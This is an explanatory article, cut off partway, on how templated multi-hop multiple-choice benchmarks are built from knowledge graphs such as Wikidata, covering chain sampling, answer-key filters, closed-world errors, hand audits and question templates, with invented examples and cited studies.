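# Building templated multi-hop multiple-choice benchmarks for language models, and where they mislead

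## What these benchmarks are and what a score is meant to show

A templated multi-hop multiple-choice benchmark tests whether a language model can combine several facts to answer one question. A program draws a chain of linked facts from a structured source, such as the free database Wikidata, and uses a template to turn the chain into a question. It then adds wrong answers and scores the model's choice. Because nobody has to write the questions individually, a small team can produce millions of them, but many of the problems with these benchmarks arise because nobody reads most of the questions.

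### One example and its vocabulary

Suppose a database holds six made-up facts about two films.

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| The Salt Road | director | Ana Petrell |
| The Salt Road | filming location | Port Amsel |
| Ana Petrell | place of birth | Lorvik |
| Ana Petrell | residence | Brenna |
| The Glass Year | director | Ivo Marsh |
| Ivo Marsh | place of birth | Tesk |

Each row is a *triple*, one fact stored as subject, relation, object. Triples connect when they share an entity, such as a film, person or city. Ana Petrell, for example, is the object of the first row and the subject of the third. Together, the triples form a *knowledge graph*, in which entities are points and relations are labelled links between them. A *hop* is one step along a link, and it uses one fact.

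From The Salt Road, one hop along "director" leads to Ana Petrell, and a second hop along "place of birth" leads to Lorvik. To turn that chain into a question, the builder writes a *template*, a sentence with slots that a program fills with entity names. Here the template is "In which city was the director of [film] born?", and the program produces:

> In which city was the director of The Salt Road born?
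>
> A. Lorvik
> B. Port Amsel
> C. Brenna
> D. Tesk

The Salt Road is the *head entity*, which the question names and where the chain starts. Petrell is the *bridge entity*. The question never names her, but she is the answer to the first hop and the start of the second. Lorvik is the *key*, the answer that the benchmark counts as correct. The other three cities are *distractors*, each chosen for a reason. Petrell shot the film in Port Amsel and lives in Brenna, and Tesk is the key to the same question about The Glass Year, which the program produces simply by changing the name in the slot.

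Items about real facts have the same structure. *ConRAG* (2026) reproduces one from the dataset 2WikiMultiHopQA that asks where the director of the 1990 film Whispers was born. The chain runs from Whispers to Douglas Jackson to Montreal. A model may have learned those facts in training, but it won't have learned where Ana Petrell was born, because she is invented. A test on invented facts therefore has to supply them first, in the prompt or by further training.

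Outside graphs, "hop" is used more loosely. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022) point out in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation* that it can mean a move between documents in one dataset and between sections of one document in another. Under their general definition, an answer a to a question q is multi-hop if the set C of available pieces of information has a subset P = {p₁, …, pₖ}, with k > 1, that entails that a answers q. In a knowledge graph the pieces are triples, so for the Salt Road question P is the first and third rows of the table and k = 2. They also distinguish bridge questions like this one from intersection questions (who has won both an Olympic medal and a Nobel prize?) and comparison questions (has Argentina or Brazil won more football World Cups?). The benchmarks discussed here consist mostly of bridge questions.

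### Why templates, and why options

Templates are attractive because they can generate questions at scale. Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, built a dataset called MegaWikiQA from a subset of Wikidata with about 4.6 million entities and over 22 million triples. Their program starts from one triple and repeatedly adds a random triple whose subject is the previous one's object, until the chain reaches a set length of one to four hops. It then nests one phrase inside another to form a question, so a walk from Marie Curie to France to François Bayrou to Bordères becomes a question about the birthplace of the head of government of Curie's country of citizenship. The team went through more than 400 candidate templates by hand, and the program produced roughly 10 million questions for each number of hops. *ReasonVQA*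 (2025), a benchmark of questions about images, lengthens its questions in much the same way, by replacing the name in a one-hop template with a sub-clause.

The answer key also takes no extra work, because it is the last entity in the chain. The builder knows which facts each question should require. If a model misses the Salt Road question, a tester can ask separately who directed the film and where Petrell was born, to find out which fact was missing or whether the model had both and failed to combine them. When people write questions freely, someone has to reconstruct the chain afterwards.

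Answer options solve a different problem, which is how to mark the answers. Without them, a model might answer "Lorvik", "the old port of Lorvik", or a paragraph on Petrell's childhood, and a person or program has to decide which of these to accept. With four options, a program only has to compare the model's letter with the correct one. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) want the field to move away from multiple choice, but in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* they grant that its marking is objective and easy to automate. The format remains common. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 40.0% used multiple choice for at least some items. MegaWikiQA also has a four-option version, with distractors that the program picks at random.

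### Where the facts come from

General graphs such as Wikidata are the usual source, because they cover films, geography, biography and much else under one set of relations. This breadth lets a builder select only the relations that suit the benchmark. Dhankhar and colleagues, for example, kept only relations that give each subject a single object, so that a question would have a single answer.

Domain databases are narrower and often messier. *BioHopR* (Kim, Abdulle and Wu, 2025) draws on PrimeKG, a biomedical graph that links drugs, diseases, proteins and phenotypes (observable traits, such as a side effect). One template names a side effect and asks for a disease that a drug with that side effect can treat. The benchmark has 7,633 two-hop questions, with about 37 correct answers each on average. Having many correct answers suits a free-answer test, but a builder who wanted four-option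 questions with one correct answer from the same source would have to keep all the others out of the distractors. *VAKRA* (2026) starts from relational databases. Its pipeline matches entities in database queries to Wikidata entries and links two queries when the output of one can serve as the input of the next. The resulting chains of two to five hops test models that use software tools.

A third way to build the graph is to extract it from text. *KNIGHT* (Amanlou, Shafiee Moghaddam and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model GPT-4o-mini to write a structured description of a topic from Wikipedia passages, extract triples from it, and repeat this for each new entity up to a set depth. A language model then writes the question and its options, where a stricter design would use fixed templates. Extracting from text can cover subjects that no database does, but an extraction error can become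 a false triple and then a wrong answer key, so *KNIGHT* filters both the triples and the finished questions.

### The inference and its conditions

A builder wants to conclude from correct answers that the model had two facts, such as that Petrell directed *The Salt Road* and that she was born in Lorvik, and combined them. Nobody observes this directly. Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that stand in for some phenomenon. Construct validity is their term for the degree to which the score is evidence about that phenomenon. Only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered any evidence of it. For templated multi-hop questions, inferring from correct answers that the model combined the facts depends on four conditions.

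The option marked as the answer must be the only correct one. If The Salt Road had a second director, born in Tesk, whom the database leaves out, then a model that picks Tesk is right but gets no credit. How often this can happen depends partly on which part of a graph the builder uses. PathQuestion, a long-standing set of two- and three-hop questions, comes with both a small filtered graph and the larger graph it was taken from. In *How Benchmark Graph Construction Shapes Multi-Hop KG Navigation*, Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (2026) followed the same relations through the larger graph and found that 5,325 of 7,105 questions gained answers that the benchmark does not list. They do not treat every one of these as a correct answer to the question as worded.

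There must also be no *shortcut*, meaning a way to reach the key without using every fact in the chain. For example, a model may have read a festival programme that describes The Salt Road as the work of a Lorvik-born director, and can then answer from that one sentence instead of combining two facts. The formal definition above allows this, because it requires only that some set of two or more facts be sufficient, even if a single other fact is sufficient too. Mavi and colleagues count shortcuts among the main difficulties in building such datasets. Hernandez and colleagues found an extreme case in PathQuestion-Large, a companion to PathQuestion, where the accepted answers for 33.0% of items include the entity named in the question, so a system can be right without making any hops.

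The options alone must not reveal the correct answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick answers from the options without the question. On MMLU-Pro, a general exam-style benchmark with ten options per question, it was right 41% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. MMLU-Pro is not a multi-hop test, but making the questions multi-hop would not prevent this, because the model was given only the options.

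Finally, the marking has to be fair. A model that writes "Lorvik" instead of its option letter, "A", has the right answer but may score zero. Bean and colleagues report that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require a particular output format, which can itself make the task harder.

Even with all this in place, a single correct answer is weak evidence, because a blind guess would pick Lorvik one time in four. High accuracy over many questions is evidence that a model can combine facts, but wrong answers do not show that it cannot, because it may just not know where Petrell was born. Bean and colleagues advise testing such background knowledge separately and adjusting the score for it.

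### The building steps

A builder who wants these conditions to hold has to do roughly the following, in this order:

1. Draw a chain of triples from the source and check that it leads to one correct answer.
2. Write a template for the chain's relations and fill in the head entity.
3. Check that the question needs every hop.
4. Choose the distractors.
5. Show a model the options without the question, to see whether they give the key away.
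6. Put the full question to the models under test and mark their answers.
7. Report the score and compare models.

It is easy to do the visible steps well and skip the third and fifth. For example, the filter in *KNIGHT* checks each item for grammar, a single correct answer, distinct options, support in the source text and relevance to the topic. A supposedly two-hop question that a model can answer in one hop would pass all five checks, and so might a question whose correct answer stands out from its distractors.

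### Who relies on them

Many people use these benchmarks to test changes to what a model knows. Dhankhar and colleagues built MegaWikiQA to test whether a model can reason with facts they had added to it. Researchers in knowledge editing, who try to overwrite single facts inside a trained model, use MQuAKE, which has over 3,000 multi-hop editing cases according to *ACE* (2025). If an edit changes Petrell's birthplace from Lorvik to Tesk, the answer to the Salt Road question should also change to Tesk. A model that answers Tesk when asked about Petrell but Lorvik when asked about the film's director can repeat the new fact but hasn't applied it to the related question.

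Some AI safety researchers want to know how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, since nobody can monitor steps that never appear in the output. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested this with templated questions of two to four hops that models had to answer immediately. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-hop questions right and 34% of the three-hop ones. Later that year, Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, tried 24 hand-written prompts on two OpenAI models and put the limit at around four to five hops for GPT-6 Astra and two to three for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) uses a stricter method, training models on invented facts so that they cannot succeed by recalling a memorised answer.

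Multi-hop questions are also used to test unlearning, the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, such as private or copyrighted material. Direct questions alone are a weak check. A model may fail a direct question about where Petrell was born and still answer the Salt Road question, which means the removed fact is still reachable through a linked one. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) tests for this with two- and three-hop questions on chains from Wikidata. It keeps only questions that the model answered correctly before unlearning, and it runs the unlearning on direct questions alone. On LLaMA-3-8B, a common method called negative preference optimisation scored 0.635 for effectiveness on direct questions and 0.406 on multi-hop ones (higher means more thorough removal).

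*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods on three models and found a less consistent pattern. Simple chain questions showed less forgetting than direct ones in 10 of the 18 combinations and more in the other eight. So chain questions can expose leaks that direct questions miss, but a tester needs both. In both studies a language model worded the questions, so these tests are similar to templated ones but not pure examples of them.

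When a benchmark tests whether knowledge has been removed from a model, a correct answer suggests that the removal failed. Shortcuts and options that give away the key, which would normally make a model look more capable, here make removed knowledge look as though it survived. Guessing has the same effect, since with four options even a model that has completely forgotten Lorvik will pick it about a quarter of the time.

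## Drawing fact chains from the source and keeping the answer key correct

The program uses the last entity in a chain as the answer key, so a false, missing or outdated triple can cause answers to be marked incorrectly. The builder therefore has to decide how to draw chains, and then discard those whose last entity is not the only correct answer.

### Three ways to draw a chain

The simplest method is a random walk. The program starts at the head entity, follows one of its outgoing links at random, and repeats. The Salt Road has two outgoing links. Half the time the walk goes to Ana Petrell, and from there it is equally likely to reach Lorvik or Brenna, so it draws the Lorvik chain one time in four. The other half of the time it goes to Port Amsel, which has no outgoing links in the example graph, so the program has to start again. Dead ends are common in real graphs too. Hernandez and colleagues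 found that 35.7% of the entities in the small graph that comes with PathQuestion-Large have no outgoing link.

Random walks also join relations that don't belong together. One PathQuestion-Large question asks for the "tracks" of Alfred Philippe Roll's place of death. The chain goes from Roll to Paris through a relation for people, then follows a relation for music recordings. Both links are in the graph, but the question's meaning is unclear.

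Breadth-first search collects everything one hop from the head entity, then everything two hops away, and so on. The program then picks its chains from the result. The builder can see all the alternatives to a chain, but the number of paths grows quickly. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, warn that a few hops from a well-connected entity can bring in thousands of others, many barely related. One entity in the larger PathQuestion-Large graph has 26,023 outgoing links.

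In practice, builders sample chains from the search. *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues, 2025) used a randomised breadth-first search on a graph extracted from chemistry papers. Each link in a chain had to come from a different source text, so that a model could not find the whole chain in one passage.

The third method fixes the relations in advance. The builder decides that "director, then place of birth" makes a sensible question and queries the database for every film where both links exist. 2WikiMultiHopQA has some patterns of this kind. According to *ConRAG*, it uses 28 logical rules to merge two relations into one, so that the father of a father becomes a paternal grandfather.

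Fixed patterns are usually the best choice for a templated benchmark, because each pattern needs its own template anyway, and a person can check a few hundred patterns but not ten million questions. The drawback is that the benchmark tests only the combinations its builder thought of.

### Four filters

Whichever method drew the chain, the program has found only one route to one answer. It should next look up every answer that the graph gives for the same question. For a graph G, a head entity h and relations r₁ and r₂, that set is

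A = {a : (h, r₁, b) ∈ G and (b, r₂, a) ∈ G for some entity b}.

For The Salt Road and the relations "director" and "place of birth", the set A contains only Lorvik. Most of the filtering consists of checking this set and the links around it.

**A chain should not return to an earlier entity.** Suppose the database also lists the people born in each city. A three-hop walk could then go from The Salt Road to Petrell, to Lorvik and back to Petrell, and the supposed three-hop question would have the same answer as "Who directed The Salt Road?" Checking the drawn path for repeats is not enough, because an earlier entity can be in A without being repeated in the path. For example, PathQuestion includes a question asking for the child of Shah Shuja's parent. A path from Shah Shuja through the parent to a brother repeats nobody, but Shah Shuja is also a child of that parent and so belongs to A. The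 program should therefore reject the chain if A contains the head entity or a bridge entity.

The program should count the objects at each hop, because checking that the answer set A has a single member is not enough. If The Salt Road had two directors, both born in Lorvik, A would contain only Lorvik, but a tester who later asked who directed the film would have two correct answers to deal with. MegaWikiQA's stricter rule, which allows only single-object relations, would exclude "director" altogether because some films have two. Counting at each hop keeps the films with one listed director, but it relies more heavily on the list being complete, since a film with one listed director may really have had two, whereas a person has only one place of birth.

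**The head entity should have no direct link to the key.** If Petrell had shot the film in Lorvik, the graph would link The Salt Road to Lorvik in one hop, and a model could reach the key by naming a city it associates with the film. The program should check for a link in either direction and under any relation, and on longer chains it should also check for any shorter route. Hernandez and colleagues cite earlier work that found several valid paths of up to three hops for 12.5% of the two-hop questions in PathQuestion-Large and 45.2% of the three-hop ones. This check finds only shortcuts in the graph, so the builder still has to test for others with a model.

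**Dates on facts that change.** Petrell's residence can change, unlike her place of birth. The builder can leave out relations like "residence", or put a date in the question and use only triples that were true on that date. Saving a dated copy of the source is useful in both cases, because anyone who later disputes a key can check it against the data the program used.

### What the source leaves out

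All four filters look for triples, so their results are only as complete as the source. Treating whatever the source omits as false is called the *closed-world assumption*. It is safe for an invented world, where the builder's triples are all the facts there are, but not for Wikidata or Freebase (an older general graph used for many question sets), where a triple may be missing only because nobody has entered it.

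The assumption can make the key wrong or incomplete, and it can let the program offer a correct answer as a distractor. The Shah Shuja question shows both problems. PathQuestion accepts only Shah Shuja himself as the answer, because the small graph behind it lists no other child of that parent. The larger graph from which the small one was taken also lists Aurangzeb, Dara Shikoh and Murad Baksh, all documented siblings. In a multiple-choice version, a program could easily offer Aurangzeb as a wrong option, and a model that chose him would be marked wrong for a correct answer.

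Builders often make the problem worse by cutting the graph down before they count answers. On the test questions in Hernandez and colleagues' audit, following the benchmark's own relations gave an average of 1.11 answers in the small PathQuestion graph and 3.17 in the larger one. For PathQuestion-Large, the averages were 1.10 and 8.41. Many of these questions therefore seem to have one answer only because the small graph omits the others. A builder can draw chains from a small graph but should compute A on the largest version available.

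### The PathQuestion audit

Hernandez and colleagues' audit, from October 2026, is the most direct evidence on how much the choice of graph matters. The team changed only the graph and kept the questions, head entities, accepted answers and relation chains the same. For PathQuestion, the small filtered graph has 3,377 triples and the larger source graph has 375,444. For PathQuestion-Large, the two graphs have 5,597 and 831,940 triples.

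They then tested five systems that answer by moving through the graph. Each system starts at the head entity, sees the outgoing links and makes up to three moves, and is correct if it stops on an accepted answer. The systems were a random walker that ignores the question, three small language models with no training for the task, and MINERVA, a navigation system that they trained separately on each graph. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged so that each question family counts equally. In the "any valid chain" columns, an answer is also correct if the benchmark's own relations lead to it in the larger graph.

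| System | PathQuestion, small graph | Larger graph | Larger graph, any valid chain | PathQuestion-Large, small graph | Larger graph | Larger graph, any valid chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walker | 17.5 | 6.8 | 12.0 | 54.1 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 63.9 | 31.4 | 47.8 | 81.2 | 30.5 | 47.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 58.0 | 30.3 | 48.7 | 76.6 | 40.9 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 59.0 | 28.9 | 47.3 | 76.9 | 39.0 | 56.2 |
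| MINERVA | 83.5 | 54.8 | 70.1 | 94.1 | 83.0 | 84.0 |

On PathQuestion-Large, the random walker gets 54.1% of the answers right without reading the question, so Qwen3 8B's 81.2% on the same graph is much less impressive than it looks. On the larger graph, the random walker gets only 7.8%.

Part of the explanation is that a system can reach only about four entities on average within three moves in the small graph, compared with about 38,000 in the larger one. The other part is that many of the benchmark's own paths visit some entity more than once. This happens in 36.7% of PathQuestion records, 68.7% of PathQuestion-Large records, and 95.2% of the three-hop records in PathQuestion-Large. Often the path ends where it began. The head entity is itself an accepted answer in 33.0% of PathQuestion-Large records, compared with 2.8% in PathQuestion. One question asks for the "recording of recording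 of Robin_Hood's recording", and its three-hop path stays at Robin Hood throughout. The first filter above would have removed all of these.

Qwen3 8B's score on PathQuestion-Large drops from 0.812 to 0.305 when the larger graph replaces the small one. Some of the answers newly marked wrong are valid, because the model followed the right relations to an answer that the key leaves out. Accepting those answers raises the score to 0.474, which recovers about a third of the loss. On the same benchmark, Ministral recovers 64% of its loss, Gemma 45%, and the random walker and MINERVA less than 10%. On PathQuestion, all five recover between about half and two thirds of their losses.

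So an incomplete answer key accounts for a large part of the drop in most cases, but rarely for most of it on PathQuestion-Large. Much of the rest probably comes from a harder search, since the number of moves available at each step of the benchmark's paths rises from about 4 to 154. A model answering multiple-choice questions from memory doesn't do that search, so these drops don't predict how far its score would fall, although the missing answers would still affect its score.

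### What people find when they check the keys

Zhang and colleagues inspected over 1,000 question-answer pairs from 16 datasets built on knowledge graphs and judged 57% of them correct on average. In the two datasets used most in this area of research, they judged 52% of 100 sampled pairs correct for WebQSP and 49.3% of 300 for ComplexWebQuestions. They sampled 60 pairs from each of most of the other datasets. Among those other datasets, the share judged correct ranged from 20% for MetaQA, a set of film questions, to 98.7% for FreebaseQA.

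These figures are rough. With a sample of 60, the figure for a dataset near the middle of the range has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The paper also gives MetaQA as 20% in one place and 25% in another, and its figures for individual datasets average closer to 56% than 57%. Several of the datasets, including WebQSP, use questions that people typed into a search engine, so 57% is not an estimate for templated benchmarks. But the figure for LC-QuAD, which does use templates, is only 38%.

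Zhang and colleagues sort the faults into six types, three in the answers and three in the questions:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Incorrect answer | "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" has the key 2005 |
| Outdated answer | The key for the current president of Peru is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016 |
| Incomplete answer | A question about an American actress known for a film she starred in accepts only Lindsay Lohan |
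| Ambiguous question | "What does George Wilson do for a living?" could refer to several people |
| Trivial question | Many FreebaseQA questions need one simple fact, and GPT-4o answered 90.4% of the set without the graph |
| Unanswerable or badly formed question | "What to do today in Atlanta with kids?" |

A program that draws chains from a graph is unlikely to ask about days out in Atlanta, but it can easily produce items that are outdated, incomplete or ambiguous. The Lohan question contains the same kind of closed-world error as the one about Shah Shuja's siblings.

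As a repair, Zhang and colleagues propose a system called KGQAGen. It starts from an entity and up to about 15 of its neighbours in Wikidata, and a language model decides whether these facts are enough for a multi-hop question. If not, the model chooses which entities to expand next. Once it has enough facts, it writes the question, the answer and a query in SPARQL, the standard language for searching knowledge graphs like Wikidata. The program runs the query and accepts the item if the results match the proposed answer. Otherwise it tries to fix the item, and discards it if that fails. Zhang and colleagues used KGQAGen to build a set of 10,787 questions. They checked 300 of them by hand and found 289 correct (96.3%).

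Running a query for every item takes little compute, and a builder with fixed templates can do it without a language model, because computing A is the same check. The check finds items where the key and the graph disagree, but it can't find facts that are wrong in Wikidata or missing from it, because the query searches the same source that supplied the chain.

### Outdated facts and missing evidence

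How much the age of the data matters depends on the subject. *DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) generated questions that describe an entity through clues from Wikidata and then ask for a calculation on its properties, such as the air pressure at the top of an unnamed mountain. Human annotators checked 354 questions and found 76% valid. Of the 86 faulty questions, 30 relied on stale or incorrect database entries, including 22 about company finances, where the figures change every quarter. If those entries had been correct, 84% of the questions would have been valid. History and geography together had only five such errors in 149 questions.

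Another 24 of the faulty questions described an entity too vaguely to pick out one answer, even though the pipeline includes a check for ambiguity. Four more attached a fact about the bridge entity to the head entity, an error that only multi-hop questions can have. Wikidata places the Nufenen Pass in the Lepontine Alps, which border the Uri Alps, but in the generated question the pass itself borders the Uri Alps. Lee and colleagues suggest recomputing answers from current values, querying Wikidata to confirm that the description fits only one entity, and having a language model from a different family look for invented clues.

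If a benchmark supplies documents for the model to read, they must also contain every link in the chain. *ConRAG* checks this for two widely used datasets by testing whether the words of each entity's name appear in the documents that should support its links. In MuSiQue, 312 of the 2,066 questions checked (15%) have at least one link that no document supports. In 2WikiMultiHopQA, 95 of 6,785 do (1.4%).

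The gap probably reflects how the two datasets choose their chains. 2WikiMultiHopQA requires the paragraph about the head entity to mention the bridge entity, and the paragraph about the bridge entity to mention the answer. MuSiQue joins existing single-hop questions whenever the answer to one appears in the next. The count is approximate because word matching misses an entity that a document calls by another name, and accepts a document that names both entities without saying how they are related. An unsupported link may leave a model that relies on the documents unable to work out the answer, however well it reasons, but it doesn't make the key false.

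A benchmark that grades the chain as well as the answer needs a second key for the chain, which is harder to get right. *ConRAG* gives the example of a question about how Mickey Mouse is related to Walt Disney. The accepted chain goes through Minnie Mouse, so an answer that goes through Ub Iwerks, who drew the first sketches of Mickey, scores zero. The researchers examined 80 such alternative chains that their system had produced on MuSiQue and judged 70 to be valid.

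### Using models to find bad keys

Language models can help find bad answer keys if they are given the evidence. In *AgentHop*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026) built four-option questions about computer-science papers, with chains that follow citations from one paper to another. They gave three models the source papers and dropped 434 of 1,651 items because the models did not converge on the key. In some of these items, a distractor was factually correct. Other automatic checks removed 68 items that models could answer without the cited paper and 71 with broken chains.

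The drawback is that models can also fail because a question is hard. Park and colleagues kept items on which two of the three models agreed with the key. Leading models later scored 70.5% on those items, compared with 79.3% on items where all three had agreed and none could answer without the cited paper. The lower-scoring items may be harder, or more of their keys may be wrong, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores.

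Khodadad and colleagues used a blunter rule and removed every question that all the tested models got wrong. That removes some bad keys, but it also removes the hardest valid questions and leaves only questions that some current model can answer. It is better to use disagreement between models to decide which questions a person should check first.

### Auditing a sample by hand

Park and colleagues also had seven graduate students check all 1,078 remaining items and mark each as pass, flag or remove. The median time per item was 88 seconds. The students raised concerns about 116 items, and the lead author retired 35 of them. Twelve of the 35 had missing or garbled source text, six barely used one of the papers in the chain, six were trivial, and six had a key that did not answer the question. The other five had various faults, and one of these items had a second defensible option.

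Each item had only one auditor, so nobody knows how often two would have agreed. The students also worked from a guide written by GPT-5.4, the same model that had written the questions, which may have made them more inclined to accept its answers. Lee and colleagues used two annotators per question, and one of the researchers then reviewed the annotations and made the final decisions. The annotators agreed on 76% of the items they compared, but much of that agreement would have happened by chance because most items were fine. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.30, so a single auditor's verdict is fairly weak evidence.

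For a templated benchmark, a reasonable procedure is as follows:

1. Finish the automatic filters, save a dated copy of the source and draw a random sample of finished items.
2. Show two people the question and options without the key. Each of them works through the hops separately, using sources other than the graph that supplied the chain.
3. Reveal the key and chain. For each item, the auditors record whether every triple is true for the date in question, whether any other answer is correct (including the other options), and whether the wording matches the chain.
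4. Have a third person settle disagreements and write down the reason.
5. Trace each error to the relation, template or filter that caused it, correct that, and regenerate all the questions it affects.
6. Draw a new sample and repeat. Report the sample size and the number of errors in the final round.

The second step matters most because an auditor who looks at the chain first will tend to confirm that the key follows from it, which the program has already established. The auditor has to look outside the small graph to find Shah Shuja's missing siblings.

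The fifth step is where templates help. A mistake in one pattern can spoil thousands of questions, but correcting the pattern repairs them all.

A clean sample proves less than people tend to assume. If a share p of all items is faulty, the probability of finding no faults in a random sample of 100 is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.030.

If an audit of 100 items finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3% at the 95% confidence level. In a benchmark of 10,000 questions, that would be 300 bad items. The upper limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the sample size, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 error-free items. At 88 seconds each, checking them takes one person a little over seven hours, or twice that in total if two people check every item. The calculation assumes that the auditors notice every fault, which is doubtful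 given the low agreement among Lee and colleagues' annotators.

An audit that finds errors also gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. Zhang and colleagues found 11 faulty items in their sample of 300, or 3.7%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 6.5%.

A random sample can also miss a whole pattern. If "director, then place of birth" accounts for 1% of the questions, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that a sample of 100 contains none of them. The auditors should also check a few items from every relation pattern. They should keep those extra items out of the overall error rate, or weight them by how common each pattern is, so that rare patterns don't count too much.

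## Writing the question templates

After a chain passes its filters, the program must turn it into a question that names only the head entity and has the key as its answer. A wording error can spoil the item even when every triple in the chain is true, because the key may no longer answer the question.

### Nesting one phrase inside another

The simplest general method gives each relation a noun phrase with one slot, such as "the director of [X]" or "the place of birth of [X]". The program puts the head entity's name in the slot for the first relation, puts the resulting phrase in the slot for the second, and continues to the end of the chain. If N₀ is the head entity's name and pᵢ is the phrase for the i-th relation, then

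Nᵢ = pᵢ(Nᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, …, k,

and the question is "What is Nₖ?" The Salt Road chain goes through these steps:

- N₀ = The Salt Road
- N₁ = the director of The Salt Road
- N₂ = the place of birth of the director of The Salt Road

The two-hop question is therefore "What is the place of birth of the director of The Salt Road?" A third hop needs another made-up fact, because Lorvik has no outgoing link. If Lorvik is in a country called Vessia, N₃ is "the country of the place of birth of the director of The Salt Road", and the key is Vessia. The relations appear in reverse order, so a reader has to work backwards from the end of the sentence.

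With this method, the number of phrases a builder must write depends only on the number of relations. For MegaWikiQA, Dhankhar and colleagues mapped each of Wikidata5M's 822 relations to one template. Writing a separate template for every ordered pair of relations could have required 822², or 675,684, templates for two-hop questions alone. The program picks the opening words to suit the answer type, such as "Who is" for a person. The questions are grammatical but soon become unnatural. A three-hop example in *Theseus in the Graph* (2026) is "Who is the nephew of the son of the husband of Penelope?"

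It helps to write several forms of each relation at once. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) has three: a full question ("What is the official language of [S]?"), a noun phrase that it nests to make four-hop questions ("the official language of [S]"), and a statement ("The official language of [S] is [O]"). A tester can use the full question to ask about one hop separately, and the statement to supply the fact in a prompt.

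Using the database's own relation labels without editing them is riskier. In *Memory Injections*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023) put triples from 2WikiMultiHopQA into the pattern "The r₂ of the r₁ of s₁ is …" for a model to complete. One of the prompts was "The country of citizenship of the director of Lilli's Marriage is", with the expected answer "Dutch". They acknowledge "many grammatical flaws" in this set and wrote another 106 pairs of prompts by hand. On the multi-hop prompts, GPT2-Large gave the expected next word an average probability of 0.157 in the handwritten set and 0.002 in the templated one. Wording probably explains only part of this gap, because the handwritten prompts are about much better-known facts, such as who the first US president was.

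### The 2WikiMultiHopQA pipeline

A builder with fewer relations can write a complete template for each combination. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues did this for 2WikiMultiHopQA, which has 192,606 questions of four types (*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, 2020).

| Type | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln? | 57,989 |
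| Inference | Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln? | 7,478 |
| Compositional | Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land? | 86,979 |
| Bridge comparison | Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet? | 40,160 |

The Salt Road question would be compositional.

For comparison questions, the team started from 17,456 questions in HotpotQA, an earlier dataset written by crowd workers. A program replaced the names with slots, and the team wrote templates by hand from the resulting patterns. For compositional questions, they chose 13 first relations, such as "director", and 22 second relations, such as "place of birth". They ended up with 799 templates for at most 286 pairs of relations, partly because questions about songs need different wording from questions about universities.

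Inference questions use the 28 logical rules, so their wording doesn't spell out both hops. This makes them shorter, averaging 8.4 words compared with 11.4 for compositional questions. But some of the rules have exceptions. One rule is that a person studied wherever their doctoral adviser works, but an adviser may have had several employers, so Ho and colleagues checked in Wikidata that the person had studied there. They also rejected a rule for inferring nationality from the country of a person's birthplace, because a person's article usually gives their nationality directly.

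**Drawing and checking the chain.** For inference and compositional questions, the program picks a random entity and follows an allowed first relation and then a second. It fetches the opening summaries of the Wikipedia articles on the head and bridge entities and applies the two conditions described earlier on which names they must mention. A third condition is that the head entity's summary must not mention the answer. (The paper also states this condition for the bridge entity's summary, but that contradicts one of the first two and looks like a misprint.) The summary for The Salt Road would have to name Petrell but not Lorvik, and the one for Petrell would have to name Lorvik. If the film's summary called it the work of a Lorvik-born director, the program would reject the question. These conditions prevent the most obvious shortcut but not all shortcuts, since a model designed for single-hop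 questions could still answer many of the items.

The conditions only test whether a name appears. Wikidata lists Hrant Dink as Rakel Dink's husband, and the first sentence of her article contains his name, but only because she heads the Hrant Dink Foundation. Ho and colleagues added rules to catch such cases, then checked 100 questions by hand and still found eight where the text and the triple did not match. With a sample that small, the true rate could be from about 4% to 15%.

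Some comparison questions ask whether two things share a property, such as whether two films' directors come from the same country. With randomly chosen pairs, the answer is usually no, so a model could score well by always answering no. The team therefore balanced the numbers of yes and no answers. To remove ambiguous cases, they also discarded comparisons that ended in a tie and bridge questions whose first relation had more than one object, such as a question about the director of a film that had two.

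This last rule covers only the first hop, although second relations such as "award received" and "child" often have several objects too. For inference questions, the team used only relations with a single value in Wikidata, which causes a problem for the rule that a father's child is a sibling. If Wikidata lists only one child for the father, either that child is the person in the question or the person is missing from the list. The third mention condition removes the first case, because a person's own paragraph contains their name. The remaining questions would then all depend on an incomplete list of children, which could be missing other siblings too.

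### Joining existing questions

Instead of writing templates, a builder can combine single-hop questions that people have already written. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, took questions from five datasets. Two questions q₁ and q₂, with answers a₁ and a₂, can be joined if

- a₁ is a named entity and q₂ mentions it
- a₂ does not appear in q₁
- the two questions come with different supporting paragraphs.

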